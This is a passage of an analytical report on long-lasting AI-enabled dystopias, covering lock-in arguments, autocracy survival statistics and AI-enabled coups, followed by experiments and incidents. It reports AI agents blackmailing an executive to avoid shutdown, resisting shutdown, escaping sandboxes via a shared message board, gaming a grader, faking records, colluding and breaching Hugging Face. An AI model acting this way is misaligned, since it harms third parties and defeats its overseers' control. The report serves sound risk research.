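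## Whether a dystopia could last

Dictators die, their officials quarrel, their subjects revolt and foreign armies invade, so no oppressive government has yet proved permanent. But Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, could change this. They think AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values without loss, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

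### The lock-in argument

Human institutions change partly because founders die and their successors read the rules differently or stop believing in them. A digital mind, one that runs as software, does not have to age, and its owners can save and copy it exactly. Founders could therefore store a mind that understands their wishes, and the institution could start it up centuries later to ask how those wishes apply to a new case. If a working copy began to depart from those wishes, the institution could replace it with a fresh copy of the original. New staff would be copies of systems whose loyalty the institution had already tested.

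Stored data decay, but error correction can make the losses tiny. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a mind and compares them regularly, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. If the institution restores the majority value at each check, a bit goes wrong only when it flips in at least two copies between checks, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. More copies reduce this further, provided no single fire or war can destroy them all.

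Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that lock-in is feasible under certain conditions. The AI systems must be aligned well enough to pursue an institution's values faithfully. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers would also have to agree to set the institution up and give it the means to defend itself. Even then, it would last only until an outside force overpowered it or it stopped in keeping with its own values.

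The alignment condition may not be met after a loss of control. If an AI system takes over because people failed to align it, possibly nobody knows how to build a reliable successor, and the system would face the same problem with every new version of itself. It might solve the problem, or copy itself unchanged and give up improving.

Gradual disempowerment raises a different difficulty because it has no founder whose values could be preserved, and an economy of competing AI systems might keep changing indefinitely. But people can stay powerless even if the values of those in power keep changing, just as no change of human government or religion has freed the chimpanzees in Ord's comparison. A lasting dystopia therefore requires much less than Finnveden and his co-authors think possible. Whoever or whatever holds power at each moment only has to keep people from regaining it.

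### How long autocracies have lasted

Modern dictatorships are the closest precedent with enough cases to count. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), recorded the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. They define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group its leaders come from, so a regime survives a dictator's fall if someone from his inner circle takes over.

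The median regime lasted 14 years. The median was eight years for military regimes, in which officers govern together, and personalist regimes, in which one man controls policy and appointments. About 13% of military regimes failed each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies.

If the yearly chance of collapse is a constant p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The first two rows below use the rates for military regimes and monarchies, and the last two use hypothetical rates.

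| Yearly chance of collapse | Time until half have collapsed | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5 years | About 1 in a million | Practically zero |
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | About 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

A regime as durable as a post-war monarchy would therefore probably fall within a century, while one twenty times as durable would probably outlast it. The 2% figure is uncertain because autocratic monarchy ended in only eight countries during the period. By a rough calculation, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 4% a year, which would put the chance of surviving a century anywhere from 37% down to 2%.

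These figures also understate how long people may live without political power. More than half of the regime breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to another autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes brought democracy. On one widely used measure, the median unbroken period without democracy was 28 years, twice as long as the median regime lasted. The 28-year figure is the better guide to the last step of the chain, because if one AI system overthrew another, a regime would end but people might be no closer to regaining control.

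### Why the rate may not be constant

Some dictatorships become more stable with age. In Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), an interview about rulers such as Vladimir Putin, the interviewee explained that personalist leaders are vulnerable to coups early on, before they have purged their rivals. After 20 years in office, they are most likely to leave by dying, and about 80% of their regimes survive the death. An average failure rate over all years would therefore make old personalist regimes look more fragile than they are.

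Uncertainty about the rate of collapse matters even if each regime's own rate never changes. Suppose half of all possible AI regimes would have a 2% yearly chance of collapse and half would have 0.1%. Applying the average rate of 1.05% to every regime gives a 35% chance of surviving a century. The correct figure is about 52%, the average of the two groups' chances of survival, 13% and 90%. Over a thousand years, the correct figure is 18%, while the average rate gives about one in 38,000. The fragile regimes collapse early, so nearly all those left are sturdy. Anyone who gives even a modest probability to a very stable kind of AI regime should therefore give a similar probability to a very long dystopia, however stable the typical regime is.

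Regime breakdowns also rise and fall in waves, according to *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which covers more than 2,000 regimes from 1789 to 2016. Regimes that collapse together provide less evidence than the same number collapsing independently. A world government would have no neighbours from which a wave could spread.

### What usually ends a regime, and what AI would change

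The economist Bryan Caplan concludes in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that totalitarian regimes could have lasted much longer than they did. By totalitarian he means governments that try to remake human behaviour through terror and total control, such as those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin and Mao were secure in power while millions of their subjects starved, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good.

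Caplan argues that totalitarian rule weakened in the Soviet Union and China mainly because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for it. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy. Caplan thinks the Soviet Union could have avoided collapse under Gorbachev if the Politburo had considered only hard-liners for the top post.

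A larger sample suggests that succession is less dangerous to regimes. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined all 79 dictators who died naturally in office between 1946 and 2012. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that the regime was intact through the following year in 87% of these cases, compared with 43% after coups, civil wars and other exits. The finding is compatible with Caplan's account, because Communist parties still ruled the Soviet Union and China a year after Stalin and Mao died, but the new leaders used power differently.

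Violent deaths have had more effect than natural ones. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, compared successful assassinations of leaders with failed attempts, where luck often decided the outcome. They found that killing an autocrat led on average to sustained moves towards democracy. One possible reason for the difference is that when a ruler grows old, the inner circle has time to agree on an heir.

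An AI ruler that could restore itself from a backup would largely remove the problem of succession. At the 87% survival rate for each leader's natural death, a regime would have about a 50% chance of surviving five such deaths in a century, so removing this risk would make a real difference. But an AI regime would still face every other cause of collapse.

**Coups and splits in the elite.** In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown*, coups are among the most common ways regimes end, along with changes directed by the rulers themselves. Dictators need officers, police chiefs and ministers, any of whom might conspire against them. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that military-led regimes last longer when power becomes concentrated in one person.

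AI could take this concentration much further by replacing the people who might conspire. Caplan thought better surveillance would do little to prolong totalitarian rule, because the greatest danger to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. He worried more about brain scans and genetic screening that might expose them. A government staffed by AI could inspect its officials' records, test them in thousands of simulated crises and delete any that failed. The ruler's safety would depend on alignment, though. If the tests missed a hidden aim, every copy of the official would share it and they could all turn on the ruler at once, which would make a coup more dangerous.

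Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that popular protest has become a more common way for autocracies to end as coups have declined. A revolt's outcome often depends on whether soldiers and workers refuse to cooperate with the regime. Obedient AI could replace them, so it would probably protect a regime more against revolt than against any other internal threat. Rebels with capable AI might offset some of this advantage, which gives a regime strong reason to keep it from them.

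Foreign rivals can threaten a totalitarian regime in both war and peace. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, after less than 13 years. In peacetime, a regime's elite can see that people abroad are richer and happier, which Caplan thinks is probably the main reason new leaders relaxed totalitarian rule. A regime can close its borders, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and gradually falls behind.

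AI could ease that dilemma by doing research at home, which would let an isolated country keep up. It could also make war more dangerous to the regime, since a rival with slightly better systems might gain a decisive advantage. A regime would be safest from both dangers if it had no rivals, so Caplan's worst case is a totalitarian government of the whole world. He adds that such a government could safely stagnate, because nobody would overtake it.

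**Bad judgement.** Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news. An AI adviser can't be imprisoned for reporting it, but one trained to please its ruler could be as useless as a frightened official, and every office that used it would get the same bad advice. AI could reduce or increase blunders, depending on how the regime trains it.

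### Caplan's estimate

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. He admitted that this involved guesswork. His conditional estimates are more useful. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and at 25% if that number falls to one.

The 25% figure implies a very stable regime. Even if a single world state were certain to become totalitarian, and did so only once, a 25% chance of lasting a thousand years would require a yearly chance of collapse no higher than about 0.14%, roughly one-fourteenth of the rate for post-war monarchies. Caplan argues that a world state would be this stable because it would have no outside rivals, but no historical case can confirm how much difference that makes.

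Caplan's estimate also leaves out most of the lock-in argument. He was thinking of brain research, genetics, psychiatric drugs and longer lifespans. He mentions AI only in a footnote, in reply to Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought modern communications would prevent any country from keeping its monopoly for long enough. A reader who thinks AI could replace disloyal officials has reason to go above 5%, while one who expects many states to have comparable AI might stay nearer 0.1%.

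### Tyranny with obedient AI

The technology that would make an uncontrolled AI hard to remove could do the same for a human tyrant. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how such a tyrant could come to power. A few people, or perhaps just one, could use AI to fight, administer and plan, and so seize a country without the broad cooperation that this has always required.

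The three authors describe several ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. The leaders of an AI company could make their models secretly loyal to them, then use those models to build later generations with the same loyalty, until the armed forces relied on such systems. A small group might also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, hack its opponents and design weapons. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists better surveillance and AI successfully aligned to bad values as further routes, and recommends audits that search models for hidden loyalties.

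Tyranny may be a more likely route to lock-in than AI takeover. A tyrant's AI follows his orders, so the alignment condition already holds to some degree, and tyrants usually want to stay in power. Death is still an obstacle, but a tyrant could order the AI to enforce his wishes after he dies. If nobody alive could then change those orders, the world would also meet the definition of loss of control, even though the AI was still following his orders.

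Measures against uncontrolled AI can make tyranny easier. Governments might need to monitor large data centres, license developers and be able to shut systems down anywhere in the world. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* warns that global monitoring and enforcement bodies may be necessary to stop the misuse of powerful technology, but that they also centralise power that totalitarians could capture. Caplan argued that exaggerated fears of doom might become the excuse for a world government, though he accepted that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people better than the present system. Caplan replied that if such a government later decayed, no free country would remain outside it.

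On Caplan's figures, moving from a world that keeps its current number of countries to one with a single state adds about 25 percentage points of risk. To be worthwhile, the change would have to reduce the risk of equally bad catastrophes by at least as much. An agency that only inspects data centres would be much more limited than a world state and should add far less risk, particularly if several rival governments have to approve every shutdown.

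Auditors who search models for hidden aims help guard against both AI-assisted coups and loss of control over AI, since such aims could come from a conspirator or from a training error. Other safeguards against these two dangers conflict with each other. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to refuse to assist a coup, but a system that judges which orders are legitimate might also refuse a legitimate order to shut down. A system that obeys every order would suit a dictator, so developers would have to give several independent authorities the ability to shut the system down without letting any of them use it however they liked.

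### Doubts that anything can be locked in

Holden Karnofsky helped popularise the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but he has listed it among the weakest points of his own case. In his Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Exact copying, one of the main supports of the argument that a dystopia could last, protects against random damage but also preserves any mistake in the original. Human officials make different mistakes, and some notice what others miss. A million identical minds might all overlook the same design fault or be compromised by the same cyberattack.

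Restarting a mind from its original state also erases whatever it has learned. A mind saved in 2050 and consulted in 2400 would need to learn about the intervening centuries before it could give useful advice, and that might change its values. The institution can test for such changes, but only with questions its designers thought to ask. A system that does not change may also lose to one that adapts, so lock-in is most plausible when one power has no rivals. 80,000 Hours takes the danger seriously but does not consider such outcomes particularly likely. A regime that wanted to lock itself in would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world.

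These doubts apply most strongly to claims that a dystopia could last millions of years. One that lasted two centuries would still span about eight generations, and it would have a 50% chance of lasting that long if its yearly chance of collapse were about 0.35%. Monarchies since 1946 have fallen at roughly six times that rate.

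## Experiments on how AI models behave

Researchers can measure what current AI systems are able to do and watch what they do when they have the chance. Such experiments bear on the first two steps of the chain, which are whether capable systems exist and whether they escape human direction, but nobody can test whether a dystopia would last two centuries.

### The length of task AI can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of what AI agents can do unaided. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This time indicates the tasks' difficulty rather than the agent's speed, and an agent may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

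METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

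P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours and a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. METR publishes the 80% figure but not the 99% one, which would require many more very short tasks. For a takeover, the higher figures may matter more, since a plan with many steps fails if one of them goes wrong and the system can't recover.

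Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest in the suite.

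Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the next model to set a record, and notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable, so the figure for Opus 4.6 is roughly the last one the suite could support, and even that was imprecise. Choices in the analysis also matter more when few tasks are long enough to challenge a model. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

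METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human work week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the original paper. The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful.

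Critics think METR's chart misleads people about real work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In that data, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR accepts part of this criticism. It compares models with people who are new to a project, and it has found that models perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when the work is scored automatically.

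These criticisms are strong if the question is how soon AI could run a company or a ministry. They are weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually check whether an attack has worked, much as METR's software checks an answer. A system could therefore be dangerous as a cyberattacker while still poor at choosing a research project.

### Self-replication and hacking

An AI system that could copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control would be much harder to switch off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tests components of this ability with 20 evaluations called RepliBench. They cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining access to computers, copying the model onto them, and staying there. One task is to pass a financial service's identity checks.

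AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access.

These tests all took place in controlled settings, often with simulated banks and cloud providers. AISI designed RepliBench mainly to show when models are not dangerous. A model that fails some of the tasks needed for replication probably can't replicate by itself, but one that passes them all still might not manage the whole sequence. If a system had to get through four stages and had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete the sequence only 13% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because a persistent agent could try again, or lower, because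 real companies might notice it and shut it out. AISI found no evidence of models trying to replicate without being asked to.

Those results are more than a year old, and AISI's newest hacking test suggests that such figures go out of date quickly. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and told models to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

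The network had no human defenders, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Still, the models went from no successes to complete success between two generations, so it is risky to infer from one generation's failures that the next will be safe.

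### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright, Caleb Larson and colleagues at Anthropic, is the most widely reported experiment on whether models behave harmfully, as opposed to whether they are able to. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at fictional companies, giving each agent a harmless business goal. In the main scenario, the agent learns from the company's emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the agent down that afternoon.

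Many of the models blackmailed him. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. When the team varied the conditions, a threat of replacement could lead models to misbehave even if their goal didn't conflict with the company's, and some models misbehaved when there was a conflict but no threat. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

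The percentages are weak evidence of how often an AI office assistant would blackmail anyone, because the researchers deliberately closed off milder options and put the compromising facts where the agent would find them. A model trained on fiction may also respond to such a set-up as a story in which the secret is meant to be used. When Anthropic published the results, it knew of no case of this behaviour in real deployments. The experiment does show that ordinary safety training had not ruled out blackmail in models from several developers, even when nobody asked for it.

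### Do models resist shutdown?

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested something close to Omohundro's prediction about the chess robot. They gave models a series of simple maths problems and, partway through, notified them that the computer would shut down before the work was finished.

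OpenAI's o3 model prevented its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs while working on a set of problems. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the number fell to seven. Those seven runs are more worrying because the model disobeyed a direct instruction, whereas in the earlier 79 nobody had told it whether to put the problems or the shutdown first.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that even the explicit instruction to allow shutdown was unclear, because the models had also been told to finish the problems and may have treated that as more important. When the two researchers reran the experiment with wording that gave shutdown priority even if work remained undone, the resistance disappeared. They concluded that the models had been confused about what people wanted and had shown no drive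 to survive.

Palisade then extended the study to 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Clearer wording reduced resistance in most cases, but some models still interfered, and one did so in up to 97% of trials under one arrangement of the instructions. The reply therefore explains o3's original result well, but not every later one.

The two groups disagree mostly about motive, which matters less for control than whether a shutdown order works. In an emergency, people give hurried and contradictory instructions, and a system that stops only when the wording is exactly right is not under reliable control. But a fault that disappears when somebody rewrites a sentence is much easier to fix than a persistent aim to stay running, and cutting the power would still have stopped any of these models.

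### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test that went wrong in July 2026. In 122 runs, agents from seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given them access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The common objection that nothing in laboratory results is real therefore doesn't apply to this test.

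Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5% to 14.4% by Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples. AISI's counts can also be broken down by model, because both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from the same run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
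| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

These intervals assume that every run was independent, which isn't quite true. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions that AISI counted belonged to a single line of activity. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the table shows. All the runs also involved one kind of task.

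In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases only human vigilance had kept the agents from succeeding.

AISI's explanation is that the agents were trying to complete the challenge, which does not require any wish for power. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led them to believe that no permitted solution existed, but other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. OpenAI notes in its account of the tests that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. The shutdown tests were ambiguous too, but ambiguity is a weaker excuse here because few people would read permission to download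 tools as permission to deceive a stranger.

The result fits the opening of Christiano's takeover scenario, in which a system trained to score well does whatever gets it a good score. Milder versions of this behavior are common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI checked for cheating in its cyber tests tried to cheat at least sometimes, by doing something forbidden or outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

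### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra that disagree

AISI next built a simulation to test whether a new model would repeat the July behaviour, this time with no real targets. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, with its cyber filters off, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on simulated software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

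Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is better than not asking, but it is a poor safeguard if the model accepts a reply that doesn't address the request.

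OpenAI's own test suggests the opposite. After its agents breached Hugging Face, the company built an evaluation of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is hard or impossible. The company reports on its launch page for Astra that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security vendor Socket, criticises the launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings.

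Both sets of results can be true. To complete an attack, a model must attempt it and have the skill to finish it, so a more capable model can have a higher completion rate even if it attempts fewer attacks. Skill can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra carried out a wider range of unsanctioned activity at a higher rate than the older models. The tests also used different situations, and a developer that targets a specific failure may remove it in one situation without removing similar failures in others. Even zero failures in 100 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

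Astra probably has no single rate of misbehaviour, so neither AISI's 29.2% nor OpenAI's zero is its "real" rate. Because the two results differ, it is unsafe to treat a developer's own test as conclusive.

### Evidence that developers can correct models

Some experiments give grounds for optimism. Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya, Mikita Balesni and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. The tests covered more than 180 situations that differed from those used in training.

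AI systems may also help with the repairs. Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors reported in August 2026 on using automated researchers, AI agents that plan and run experiments, to mitigate ten alignment failures. Many theories of takeover assume that AI research speeds up while safety research stays at human pace. If agents can do both, the gap between them need not widen. But the ten failures were already known. AISI concluded from its Astra simulation that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains an open technical problem, and an automated researcher can't test a repair for a fault nobody has noticed. People would also have to trust the agents or check their work.

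Misbehaviour is rare in most ordinary tests. Socket cites 54,218 simulated tasks in which Astra drew 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol 73, less than one task in 700 for either model. OpenAI says in its safety overview that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or destroying data. It still rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level of its own scale, and a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, even if it does so less often than the model before it.

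Developers' ratings go out of date quickly, and outsiders can rarely check them. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR examined that claim in the 11-week study that Christiano cited. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

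This suggests that a rating could be out of date within a few months. It doesn't prove the August rating was wrong, because the two judgements cover different months and the range includes values well below the threshold.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. To measure it, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human comparison group reached 92%.

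Schoen and colleagues showed that recognising a test affects how a model behaves. When they altered a model's written reasoning to make it more aware of being tested, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. Their training had made the models mention tests more often, so part of the drop in the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% may reflect better recognition of tests instead of better behaviour.

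The blackmail study suggests how large the effect could be. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said it thought the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. If a model with these two rates recognises half its tests, its measured rate will be about 31%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate will fall to about 11%, even though the model behaves the same way in situations it believes to be real.

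These figures need some caution because nobody assigned the beliefs at random, and what a model states may not match what drives its behaviour. The bias can also run the other way, since a model that suspects it is in a game may do things it would not do to real people. AISI has mixed evidence on whether its July agents knew their targets were real, and it names awareness of the simulation as the main limit on its results for Astra. We therefore cannot apply a fixed correction for evaluation awareness.

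Models could also hide their abilities by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some do this when told to. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts from earlier tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging and found none, although a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search relied largely on the models' written reasoning, so it could have missed sandbagging that didn't appear there.

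### From one bad act to lasting power

Even a perfectly realistic experiment would measure only part of step 2. To gain lasting power, a system would have to avoid detection or survive it, obtain money and computers, keep them while people tried to take them back, and keep acting after the task that led to its first bad act had ended. The July agents acted against outsiders for up to three days before an alarm revealed them. AISI then stopped every run within an hour, and none of the agents had tried to break into AISI's own systems.

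The experiments also provide more evidence about takeover than about gradual disempowerment. A well-behaved agent would pass every test described here even if a company gave it more authority each year. The closest of these laboratory results to a collective loss of control came in the July runs, when later agents reused abandoned accounts and files, so an agent's work could continue after that agent was gone.

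## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their limits

The largest known case of AI agents building on one another's work came in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two long accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report, which begins with the first warning signs in April. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which also studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files they had sent one another.

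### How the agents got out

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what they can reach. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that relied on online documents it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied agents with software. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file on the server. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had used information from the board to reach the internet.

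OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Around 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the server, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI then discovered the intrusion, rebuilt the server, closed the flaw the agents had used and restarted its tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

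### What they were trying to achieve

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must try to break into a program through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

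On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a new board by asking for ideas. Within hours, agents there had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, and they could have submitted those answers for full marks. But they had read the research paper behind the test and inferred that the automated grader would also check how they had found each answer. They spent days trying to get round this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

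The two reports differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, since many already had the answers. Their version is more troubling, because a stolen answer is useful only once and learning to deceive a grader helps on every test. In the cases they saw, though, the agents' written reasoning about faking records always concerned the automated grader, never human reviewers.

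Roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used the board. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some agents persuaded others whose computing budgets were nearly used up to run experiments that would probably ruin their own scores. In at least 96 transcripts, agents inserted fake entries to test whether they could disguise what they were doing.

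The attack spread quickly through this group. Of 533 agents already on the board when it began, more than 90% joined. Their reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group. A few may have chosen not to join. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes an agent that called the activity malicious and took no part.

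### Nine days before OpenAI knew

On 10 July an agent found working access keys for Hugging Face accounts that people had left exposed online. Early the next day the agents obtained internal files from Hugging Face's servers through another discovery, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. Within 13 hours they had gone from a single foothold to administrative access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the platform's server processes, took private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

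The attack had mostly subsided before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended those runs, but they could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

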